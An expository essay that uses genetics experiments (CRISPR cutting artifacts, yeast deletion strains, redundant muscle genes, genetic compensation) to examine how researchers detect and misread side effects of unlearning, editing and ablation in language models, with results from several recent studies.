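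Tumour cells often have many extra copies of a stretch of chromosome. Aguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic Copy Number Dictates a Gene-Independent Cell Response to CRISPR/Cas9 Targeting*, screened 33 cancer cell lines and found that genes in these amplified regions looked essential unusually often. But cutting unexpressed genes, or DNA containing no genes, in the same regions also reduced cell growth. When Cas9 targeted a sequence that occurs in many places, the harm increased with the number of places. The number of cuts caused the damage, since every extra copy of a region gives Cas9 another place to cut.

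This artifact was especially misleading because cancer researchers already expected tumours to depend on genes in amplified regions. The false results looked like successes.

Cutting DNA where there is no gene is a very good control, and neural networks have a direct equivalent. A researcher can change the same number of weights elsewhere in the network to find out whether a side effect comes from losing knowledge or just from changing many weights.

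### Mutations that nobody made

Even an accurate deletion may be followed by other genetic changes. Vence reports in *One Gene, Two Mutations* that Marie Hardwick's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was studying cell death in yeast when it noticed that cells from a single deletion strain varied genetically. Xinchen Teng ruled out contamination and a badly made knockout as the cause.

Teng and colleagues (2013) then examined the wider collection of yeast deletion strains, which geneticists use to work out gene functions. Most strains had acquired another mutation that affected how the cells responded to nutrients or heat. A trait that seemed to result from the deletion could therefore result from the second mutation.

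Repeating the knockout wouldn't always reveal that a second mutation caused the side effect. Strains in which the same gene was deleted independently often acquired mutations in the same second gene, which suggests that losing the first gene made those mutations advantageous. The resulting side effect recurs and follows from the deletion, but it isn't evidence of what the deleted gene normally does. Similarly, if a developer continued to train a model after unlearning and only then tested it, some of the measured changes could come from the later training.

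### Whether unlearning changes the right weights

An ablation changes only the component the researcher chooses, though the replacement value may cause errors in later layers. An unlearning algorithm can change any weight it has access to, and researchers usually judge it by the model's answers. It might erase the stored knowledge, or it might leave that knowledge intact and alter other weights until the model stops giving those answers.

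In an ordinary model, nobody knows which weights hold a given fact. An interpretability method can suggest some, but testing a removal method against those suggestions only measures whether the two methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the knowledge would be stored before the model learned it.

The researchers took the details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided the people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then continued training two open models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups later became the forget set and three the retain set. Five percent was close to the minimum, because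 with 1 or 2 percent the models didn't memorise the details well enough to test.

To measure how accurately an unlearning algorithm targeted the forget groups, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how strongly the algorithm had changed it. They summarised the scores with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Suppose two forget weights changed by 5 and 2 units, and three other weights by 4, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a forget weight with another weight, and the forget weight changed more in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. The AUC is 1 when every forget weight changed more than every weight elsewhere, and about 0.5 when the algorithm changed weights without regard to the target.

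The researchers compared four methods. AlphaEdit rewrites facts in selected MLP layers and is designed to leave the output for other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts of the model where the forget and retain sets differ most, and trains only those. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. OracleGrad combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It is a benchmark rather than a practical method, because the researchers restricted it to the weights they knew held the forget set.

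The table shows the results when the models had to forget email addresses. The two recall columns give the percentage of tokens in the right answer that the model still produced. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Model and method | AUC | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | Change on MMLU (points) | Change on ARC-Easy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
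| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | −6 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | −18 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | +2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | −2 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 | −20 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 | −2 |

None of the three practical methods targeted the right weights much better than chance, even though Boglioni and colleagues scored the changes in several ways and reported each method's best score. OracleGrad's AUC was high only because it could change no other weights. But it removed the addresses almost completely while preserving the retained details, with little loss of general ability. The forgotten details were also among the hardest to recover after OracleGrad.

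SimNPO removed most of the email addresses but changed weights almost indiscriminately. It also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by nearly 29 points. OracleGrad removed the same addresses from the same model and lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so most of SimNPO's damage can't be due to structure shared between email addresses and academic knowledge, though someone who saw only SimNPO's MMLU score might have concluded that it was.

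Poor targeting doesn't always cause visible damage, though. In the larger model, MemFlex had an AUC of 0.500 but scored as well as OracleGrad in every other column of the table. It also did serious damage that the recall scores don't show. The model still ranked the right token highest at each step for the retained details, but it gave those answers a probability of 0.0 percent, compared with 99.9 percent after OracleGrad.

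The test may also be harder than unlearning in practice. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights individually and at random through the model, so no group matched a head, neuron or layer that an algorithm could find. Models may store naturally learned facts more compactly or spread them even more widely. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified weight vectors that encode particular concepts in two models that had learned them in the normal way. It found that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran, whereas ablating them directly removed the knowledge. These results agree with those from the planted data, but the study had to find the vectors itself and could have missed other places where the models stored the same knowledge.

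The test was lenient in one respect. The forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of detail, because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind. It would be harder to make a model forget one person's email address while remembering another's, and side effects on such closely related facts are often the ones that matter.

### Whether the right location helps

Besides targeting specific weights, OracleGrad uses a different loss from SimNPO and can change only about 15 percent of the eligible weights. That limit alone might protect other abilities, even if the permitted weights were the wrong ones. The obvious control is to run the same algorithm on an equally large set of wrong weights, the equivalent of cutting DNA between genes, but *LACUNA* doesn't report one.

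Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, had already run a control of this kind in a similar experiment. They first trained two models on the fictional authors who were to be retained. They then trained the models on the remaining authors, updating only a random 10 percent of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Finally, they made the models unlearn these authors by updating either the same vectors or another random 10 percent.

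The right vectors gave no reliable advantage over the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention from 0 to 1 for four algorithms and two models, with five random seeds each. The average scores for the right and wrong vectors never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant. The choice of algorithm mattered far more, with averages ranging from 0.44 to 0.64.

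The algorithms work from the model's final answers, which might make them too crude to benefit from choosing the right vectors. So Lee and colleagues also trained the chosen vectors to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The wrong vectors could match those outputs about as well as the right ones.

Every layer adds its result to the residual stream. If one layer adds 3 in favour of an answer, another layer can learn to subtract 3 when the same question comes up. This removes the answer without changing the weights that stored it. Whether it harms other answers depends on how precisely the second layer distinguishes that question from others. If the layer also subtracts 3 for similar questions, the model will answer those worse too, even if it stored their answers in different weights.

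Researchers who edit facts had found much the same thing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, in which they corrupted the name of the fact's subject, such as a city, so that the model lost the answer, then restored the activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. They also used the editing method ROME to make the model give a false answer, and compared the two results layer by layer.

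In experiments by Hase and colleagues, the choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8 percent. They also tested several editing methods and other versions of the task, including erasure, where finding the fact might be expected to matter more. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 percent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one can override what others have contributed.

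Knowing where a network stores a fact does not necessarily show where best to remove it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 synthetic facts through known sets of weights and built a score that located them with an AUC of 0.981. The set that had stored a fact was the better place to remove it in only 17 cases. The small added matrices trained by LoRA were the better place in 35 of the 36, whether or not they had stored the fact. The best place also depends on the algorithm. When Qian and colleagues selected the same number of weights to change for NPO and for SimNPO, only about 14 percent of all the weights selected were in both selections.

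In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) also found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which components to edit. Editing the components it selected often worked no better than training the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to find the components that put an answer into words at the end, instead of those that look it up.

Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup stage for facts such as which sport an athlete plays by training simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly were presumably adding the information. They then changed the sport the model associated with some athletes by training only the MLPs in those layers. They also tested a broader collection of facts, for which they identified the lookup MLPs by their effect on the components that later produced the answer.

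Edits to the lookup layers carried over far better than other edits to multiple-choice questions about the edited athletes, a format the training hadn't used. After these edits, the forgotten sports were also harder to recover. In the broader collection, edits elsewhere spread slightly more to similar facts that should have stayed the same. When the edits covered every athlete in one sport, however, most locations performed about equally.

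These results don't necessarily contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who put the knowledge in random vectors with no special position in the computation. Natural lookup layers supply information to everything after them, so removing a fact there should affect every way of asking for it. That is a good reason to target those layers for thorough forgetting, but the evidence that targeting them prevents side effects is much weaker.

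*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) applies the control that CRISPR researchers learned to use. It chose parts of a model by their causal effect on the hazardous-knowledge questions, then compared changing those parts with making the same changes to an equal number of random parts. When it changed a small or moderate number of parts, changing the chosen ones usually reduced accuracy on those questions much more. The difference often shrank when it changed many parts. The chosen parts clearly mattered for the target ability, but this comparison doesn't show whether changing them spared other abilities.

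The dispute over location makes side effects harder to interpret. If an algorithm can remove knowledge of biology by changing weights that don't store it, other abilities may suffer because they depend on the weights it happened to change. Their failure would then be poor evidence of what biology shares with the rest of the model's knowledge.

### Damage set off by a single word

Unlearning can also affect the wrong text rather than the wrong weights. An algorithm meant to make the model fail on a subject may instead train it to fail whenever certain words appear.

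In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B after it had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They replaced one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, a frequent term in the forget set. One question asks what symptoms a patient will have if a lesion presses on the facial nerve. The right answer stayed the same and the new wrong answer was absurd, so the question should have become slightly easier.

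It did for the original model. The table gives accuracy in percent. DPO here trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the forgotten answer. The penalties are two ways of keeping its predictions on other text close to the original model's. The last column shows results with Dang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which adds a little random noise to the activations or predictions that the model must preserve on retain texts.

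| Model | Ordinary questions | With the virus's name | With the name, after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| NPO, squared-error penalty | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| NPO, Kullback–Leibler penalty | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| SimNPO, squared-error penalty | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |
| DPO, squared-error penalty | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |

RMU's score fell by 9.5 points because of one irrelevant name, and DPO's fell by 28.6, to the level of chance. All of these models scored fairly well on the ordinary questions, so the usual check for side effects would have missed the problem.

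Most of the correct answers came back when the virus's name was removed, which wouldn't happen if unlearning had erased what the model needed to answer. The model that failed the question about a facial nerve could therefore still have contained the relevant anatomy. But this kind of damage is easy to mistake for a loss of shared knowledge. Real questions about medicine are more likely than questions about music to mention viruses, so an unlearned model would fail more often on medicine. The damage would grow with similarity to the forget set, as it would if medicine and dangerous virology used the same structure.

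Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The forget set corresponds to the tampered data, although nobody intends an attack. Under RMU, a word that occurs throughout the forget texts is an easy cue, and the model can learn to scramble its activations whenever the word appears, regardless of what the text is about.

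The retain set did not discourage this because it was Wikitext, which dates from 2016, and the virus wasn't named until 2020. The name therefore couldn't have appeared in the retain texts, where the loss would have penalised the model for scrambling its activations.

Two further results support the idea of a learned trigger. When Dang and colleagues had RMU push forget texts towards a longer random vector, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall further. Training with noise repaired much of this damage, as the table shows, while accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed between about 28 and 30 percent. If the missing knowledge had caused the failures, the repair should have brought that knowledge back too. However, the repaired models regained forgotten knowledge faster when the researchers trained them on it again.

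The noise also improved accuracy on the exam's ordinary questions about college biology and computer security, subjects like those that suffered in the first Zephyr experiment. Some of the apparent loss of textbook knowledge may therefore have been a reaction to the vocabulary. Vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the loss, because the noise also raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 0.5 to 3.3 points for the methods in the table, and slightly weaker forgetting would help with neighbouring subjects too. A researcher could separate these explanations by rewriting the failed questions without words typical of the forget set, and by adding equally odd but harmless words to questions the model still answers correctly.

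## Redundancy and undetected effects

A model that fails a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. Researchers can also remove something important and see no effect. Yeast geneticists met this second problem on a large scale when a group of laboratories deleted the roughly 6,000 genes of baker's yeast one at a time. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that the cells could live without any one of about 5,000 of them.

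Yeast is unlikely to carry thousands of useless genes. When deleting a gene seems to do no harm, probably either other parts of the cell can do its work, or the gene does work that the laboratory's tests didn't require. Both explanations could also apply when researchers remove part of a language model and it seems to lose nothing.

### Spare copies and distributed functions

Redundancy means that other parts can already do the removed part's job. In a genome, it often starts when an error duplicates a gene, leaving the cell with two copies that do the same thing. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, contrast this with distributed robustness, in which no two parts do the same job but the system still copes with a loss. For example, if a mutation blocks one chain of chemical reactions, a cell may make the same product by another chain that shares no enzyme with the first.

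Félix and Wagner's main example is the vulva of the worm *C. elegans*, which normally develops from three cells in a row of six. The protein GAP-1 inhibits Ras, part of the signalling pathway that tells cells to form the vulva. The protein SLI-1 promotes the breakdown of the receptor that detects the signal. The two proteins act at different steps, and neither is a spare copy of the other. Worms that lack only one of them have a normal pattern of cells, but in worms that lack both, too many cells take on vulval roles. Félix and Wagner infer that the pattern stays at three cells over a range of signal strengths, so losing one inhibitor leaves the signal within that range and losing both pushes it out.

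In 2003, geneticists used growth measurements for nearly every single-gene deletion in yeast to estimate that duplicate genes account for at least a quarter of the deletions with no effect. The cells were more likely to tolerate the loss of a gene if it had a duplicate, especially if the two copies had similar sequences. Losing the more active copy of a pair was more likely to cause severe harm than losing the other. A later analysis, based on a direct search for pairs of genes that compensate for each other's loss, also put the contribution of duplicates at about a quarter.

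Many tolerated deletions remain to be explained. The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner argued in 2005 that distributed robustness matters at least as much as duplicate genes, partly because duplicates tend to diverge in function. *Understanding redundancy and resilience* (Hunter, 2022) also gives a reason to doubt that cells keep many pure backups. It quotes the yeast geneticist Charlie Boone, who points out that natural selection would not preserve a gene whose only role is to replace another that fails, unless such failures were common. A surviving duplicate has usually acquired some additional role, so deleting it may have side effects even if it also serves as a backup.

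When a duplicate gene hides the effect of a deletion, a geneticist can reveal the effect by deleting both copies. Distributed robustness is harder to detect because there may be no particular second gene to delete.

### MyoD and Myf5

Muscle genes are one of the clearest examples of redundancy in genetics. By the early 1990s, geneticists knew that switching on any one of four related genes, *MyoD*, *Myf5*, *MRF4* or *myogenin*, could turn many other kinds of cell into muscle. Yet mice without *MyoD*, which had therefore looked like a master switch, were healthy and had no obvious muscle defects, as *Wnt3a signal pathways activate MyoD expression by targeting cis-elements* recounts. Mice without *Myf5* died at birth because their ribs were incomplete and they couldn't breathe, but they too had apparently normal skeletal muscle.

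*MyoD or Myf-5 is required for the formation of skeletal muscle* (1993) reports crossing the two lines to produce mice without either gene. These mice were born alive but could not move, and they soon died. They had no skeletal muscle and no detectable RNA from genes specific to it.

The single knockouts had shown only that a mouse missing either *MyoD* or *Myf5* can make muscle if it still has the other. It would have been wrong to conclude from them that neither gene was important for muscle.

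The 1993 double knockout was misleading too, because its *Myf5* mutation also damaged the neighbouring gene *MRF4*. In 2004 geneticists compared three *Myf5* mutations that affected *MRF4* to different degrees, and found that mice lacking both *MyoD* and *Myf5* still formed skeletal muscle if *MRF4* worked. *Sequential association of myogenic regulatory factors and E proteins at muscle-specific genes* gives the corrected result that no skeletal muscle forms when all three genes are missing. The redundancy found in 1993 was real, but it involved three genes rather than two.

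*MRF4* also overlaps with *MyoD* later in development. *Overlapping functions of the myogenic bHLH genes MRF4 and MyoD* (1998) suggests that muscle needs a minimum total amount of these related proteins, which different combinations of the genes can supply. If so, a mouse could lose much of the supply without any visible defect, but would have less to spare if it lost another gene.

A normal final result can also hide an earlier problem. Arnold and Braun (1996) report in *Targeted inactivation of myogenic factor genes reveals their role during mouse myogenesis* that mice without *Myf5* form the myotome, the embryo's first muscle tissue, considerably late but then catch up. A researcher who examined only newborn mice's muscles would miss the delay.

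### Tests that are too narrow

Losing *MyoD* does have an effect of its own, which appears when muscle has to regenerate. The *mdx* mouse lacks dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, so its muscles keep breaking down and have to regenerate. *Humanizing the mdx mouse model of DMD* reports that *mdx* mice that also lack *MyoD* have much less muscle, develop curved spines within three to five months and die early. The gene is important for the cells that repair muscle, but a healthy mouse in a cage has little muscle damage to repair.

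Hunter describes a similar case. In 1992 researchers found that mice without the prion protein, which is abundant on nerve cells, seemed to develop and behave normally. They assumed that the mice had some backup for it. Later work revealed several subtler roles for the protein, and one group reported that it gives mice some protection against influenza, which no experiment on uninfected mice could have shown. The absence of symptoms was not good evidence of a backup, because nobody knew what the protein did, so they didn't know which symptoms to look for.

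Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) tested this explanation across the whole yeast genome in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*. About 80 percent of yeast deletions have no obvious effect on cells in rich medium, where food is plentiful. The researchers measured the growth of the deletion strains in 1,144 experiments with different drugs and other stresses, and found that 97 percent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

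So most of the genes that looked dispensable had a use that the original test didn't reveal. Any claim that a gene is dispensable therefore needs to specify the conditions. Redundancy is still possible, since a duplicate may cover for a missing gene in one condition and not in another. Measuring only growth can also miss effects. *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* notes that deletions with no effect on growth can still change a cell's metabolism.

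Running more tests also increases the risk of false alarms. If a test wrongly shows an effect once in a thousand times, a gene with no effect would still have a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1144) of producing at least one false alarm in 1,144 such tests. A broad search for side effects therefore needs either a stricter standard of evidence than a single test does or a second round of experiments to confirm its findings.

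### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented redundancy in a language model is in the heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about Mary and John. Gong and colleagues measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. The margin was 2.57 in the intact model, and ablating the three main name-mover heads reduced it by only 0.28. From this result alone, a researcher might have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

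Eight backup name movers make up for most of the loss. When Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. As with the muscle genes, removing them separately had made the group's contribution look much smaller than it is.

The researchers wanted a way to find such backups without knowing about them beforehand. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set of heads that the analyst already believes to be important. It then measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the important set in place and once with that set ablated. A backup should matter much more the second time. The score for head *u* and important set *S* is

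score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z_0 − z_u)

Here z_0 is the intact model's logits, and the other subscripts show which heads have been ablated. E measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across all tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over many prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor E. The method doesn't require correct answers to the prompts.

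Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can't always distinguish backup heads from irrelevant ones. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two components' values, a = 2 and b = 1, and ignores a third component, n = 1. Setting either b or n to zero leaves the output at 2, and small changes to either have no effect. Every such test on the intact model gives identical results for b and n, even though b is a backup and n is irrelevant. If the researcher first sets a to zero, the output falls to 1. Also setting b to zero then reduces it to 0, while setting n to zero still has no effect.

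This is a serious problem for anyone who maps a network by ablating one part at a time. A more sensitive measurement wouldn't solve it, because in such a case there is no effect to measure until the main component is removed.

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the main three and checked whether the eight known backups came near the top. Their method had an AUC of 0.941, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the main heads were removed reached only 0.758, because many heads with large effects then had large effects before the removal too.

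Because only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking with a high AUC can still place several false candidates near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking, was 0.557 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.098 for the best intact-model method.

The backups become important when the main name movers are missing, not after just any disturbance of similar size. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most resembled the main name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed task performance and changed the output. Starting from the 16 closest matches, the method recovered the backups with an average AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

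The backup in the proof is completely dormant, but the real ones contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 when the main heads are removed. Boone's point about duplicate genes probably has a counterpart in neural networks. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, so it would be unlikely to produce a head that never affects the output.

The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran twelve further tests on four kinds of head, comparing their scores with a separate measure of how much each head helped after a loss. The two agreed in direction in eleven tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they also studied induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. The heads their method selected accounted for more of the missing function than random heads in all eight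 models, but did better than an obvious alternative, the next-strongest induction heads, in only five.

### How backups hide side effects

Redundancy can hide side effects as well as intended effects. Suppose a model's main name mover heads also help it write dialogue, but other heads can supply the names when the main ones are removed. Ablating the main heads would leave the dialogue intact, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them for dialogue.

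Unlearning makes it more likely that redundancy will hide a side effect. Developers usually continue training until the model fails on the forget set, so any backups for the target knowledge have to stop working too, but they don't try to disable the backups for other abilities. If a model uses the same structure for dangerous virology and for medicine, but has a second way to answer medical questions, unlearning may remove the shared structure without lowering the medical score. The score would then stay the same because of the backup, not because the model stores the two subjects separately.

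Conditional co-ablation offers only limited help with this. The analyst must first name the important heads, which nobody knows for most abilities. The method also works best when a few heads take over. If an ability survives because hundreds of parts each contribute a little, as in distributed robustness, each part may become only slightly more important than before.

Removing a function completely doesn't have to disrupt much else, though. When Gong and colleagues ablated the main name movers and the known backups, the model's predictions on unrelated text changed by 0.09, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When they ablated eight random heads in place of the backups, the change was 0.24. But these figures are averages over general text, so a serious failure in a rare task would barely affect them.

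### Knowledge holes

Developers who test an unlearned model on only a few standard benchmarks are much like geneticists who grew yeast only in rich medium. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that such benchmarks miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that cannot be answered from the forget set. The last condition excludes knowledge that the developer meant to remove.

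They searched for holes near the forget set by having a language model write harmless questions about keywords from that set's texts. For example, if a forbidden text mentions mixing two chemicals, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

The study tested four unlearning algorithms. Three, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, made Mistral-7B forget 50 harmful examples on subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant replies and on a retain set. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set, and NPOGD adds ordinary training on the retain set to NPO. The fourth algorithm, RMU, removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions, also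 graded out of 10. Each pair of figures gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Algorithm | Nearby questions, average grade | Nearby questions graded 1 after unlearning | MT-Bench | MMLU (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 percent | 6.7 → 5.1 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 percent | 6.7 → 5.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 percent | 6.7 → 6.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
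| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 percent | 7.3 → 7.0 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

None of the original models' answers to the nearby questions received a 1. NPOGD is the most striking case, since its MMLU score didn't fall but nearly a third of its answers to nearby questions became almost worthless.

The format of the exam explains part of the gap. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can pass by picking letters even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. MT-Bench requires written answers, and its scores did reflect some of the damage. Ko and colleagues call the changes on standard benchmarks modest, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, LLMU lost almost 11 percentage points, a drop that a careful developer would have noticed.

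To search more widely, the researchers also trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly and when the questions differed from earlier ones. They kept only questions that had earned the top reward for a useless answer. In the final sets, between 82.3 and 98.7 percent of the unlearned models' answers received a score of 1. These percentages don't measure how often a user would see a failure, because the questions were selected for causing failures. They do show that such questions exist and that a program can find dozens or hundreds of them. Some of the questions were weak examples of lost ability, since the original Mistral model averaged only about 6 out of 10 on these questions.

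The experiment also doesn't prove that "knowledge holes" are gaps in knowledge. After RMU, for example, Zephyr could not write a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. It may have lost that knowledge, or the word "virology" may have triggered the kind of disruption that Dang and colleagues found with the name of a virus. Questions written from keywords in the forget set are especially likely to contain such triggers.

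Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions they had found. One version of this training raised the average grade on the nearby questions to 7.5, but 10 percent of the model's responses to the harmful prompts became harmful again. Another raised the grade to 7.2, but 90 percent of the responses became harmful again. Both grades overstate the repair because the model was tested on the same questions it was trained on.

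Adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning kept the harmful responses from returning, but a new search after each round found new failures. Over three rounds, the share of nearby questions graded 1 went from 38.5 percent to 8.1, then to 65.2 and 27.6. Protecting the known weak points evidently doesn't protect those the search hasn't yet found.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that handle images as well as text. It describes its evidence as preliminary, and its tests mostly concern text. It is still unknown whether making a model forget pictures of weapons harms its recognition of tools or sports equipment.

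### Automated audits

Ko and colleagues looked for bad answers, but a side effect can also be a change of subject, tone or attitude that wouldn't count as an error on a test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding side effects that doesn't require the researcher to guess them in advance.

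The method gives the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another language model then receives the hypothesis and a new response, without being told which model wrote it, and rates how well the response fits each model's description. The hypothesis passes if these ratings separate the two models better than chance would allow. The threshold for passing accounts for how many hypotheses were tested, which limits false alarms from a broad search.

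To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated topic identified the persona. Real side effects are likely to be subtler than the effects of an explicit instruction, so this check shows only that the method works when the difference is large.

They then audited three altered models using three collections of prompts. Persona covers 135 kinds of attitude and behaviour. BOLD contains openings for the model to complete, many of them about particular people. TruthfulQA is the test of common misconceptions. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

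| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts with ROME | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The Harry Potter model was a version of Llama-2-7B treated with WHP. An audit that used only the Persona prompts would have found no problems with it. On BOLD, however, the model was more likely than the original to leave blanks, get people's roles wrong or write something vague. A plausible reason is that WHP replaces specific names and details with generic ones, and many BOLD prompts call for specific details about people.

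The damage was mild. The BOLD hypotheses that passed had an average AUC of 0.59, not far above chance, and the highest was only 0.644.

The edited model began to bring Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union into unrelated answers. When asked to continue a text about an entertainer, it would often describe a politician. This side effect seems to come from the ten new facts the edit inserted, one of which was about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard version of the Persona test, which compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", showed almost no change.

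Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a hypothesis can pass without being accurate in every detail. Many hypotheses bundle several differences, and one real difference may be enough to tell the models apart. The method also examines typical responses, so it can miss rare failures. Ko and colleagues' search can find rare failures but can't measure how rare they are. The audit costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so expense is not a good reason to skip it.

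### What a narrow side-effect profile shows

If an altered model passes every test of its other abilities, the result supports only a limited claim about similar prompts. Suppose a developer randomly samples 161 of its users' medical questions, and the model answers all of them properly. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^161, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 1.8 percent. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than about 1.8 percent of such questions. If users ask a million such questions a day, that could still mean up to 18,000 failures a day, and the calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of questions.

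A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model stored the removed knowledge separately from the rest. The remaining abilities may have lost a part they used and relied on a backup, as happened in the mice without *MyoD*. To make a convincing case for separate storage, a researcher would need more sensitive tests of those abilities. Harder questions might reveal the damage, as might a measure of the model's confidence in its answers, which can fall a long way before the answers change. Ablating likely backups would be a more direct test. If medical answers held up in the original model after that ablation but collapsed in the unlearned one, the unlearning had probably damaged something the model used to answer medical questions, even though its scores on every medical exam had been normal.

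## Compensation after a loss

Compensation is a change elsewhere in a system that is triggered by a loss and reduces its effect. It differs from redundancy, in which a yeast cell, for example, survives the loss of a gene because a duplicate was already doing the same work. Rossi and Kontarakis (2021), in *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance*, draw the same distinction and give the loss of dystrophin as an example of compensation. People who lack this protein gradually lose their muscle and usually die young. The *mdx* mice also lack it but have a milder disease, and their muscles contain extra utrophin, a related protein. At least part of the increase comes from a feedback loop. Without dystrophin, the proteins that stabilise the surface of a muscle fibre hold together poorly, which triggers signals that raise utrophin levels.

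When an animal compensates for a lost gene, some of its other genes become more or less active than usual. These changes may hide an effect of the loss, and they may also cause effects of their own.

### Zebrafish without *egfl7*

The gene *egfl7* codes for a protein in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. When researchers knocked it down in zebrafish embryos with morpholinos, the vessels formed badly. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) made fish with a mutation that cuts the protein short (*Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*). Fewer than 5 percent of the mutants had bleeding in the brain. Their vessels otherwise looked normal, and they grew into fertile adults.

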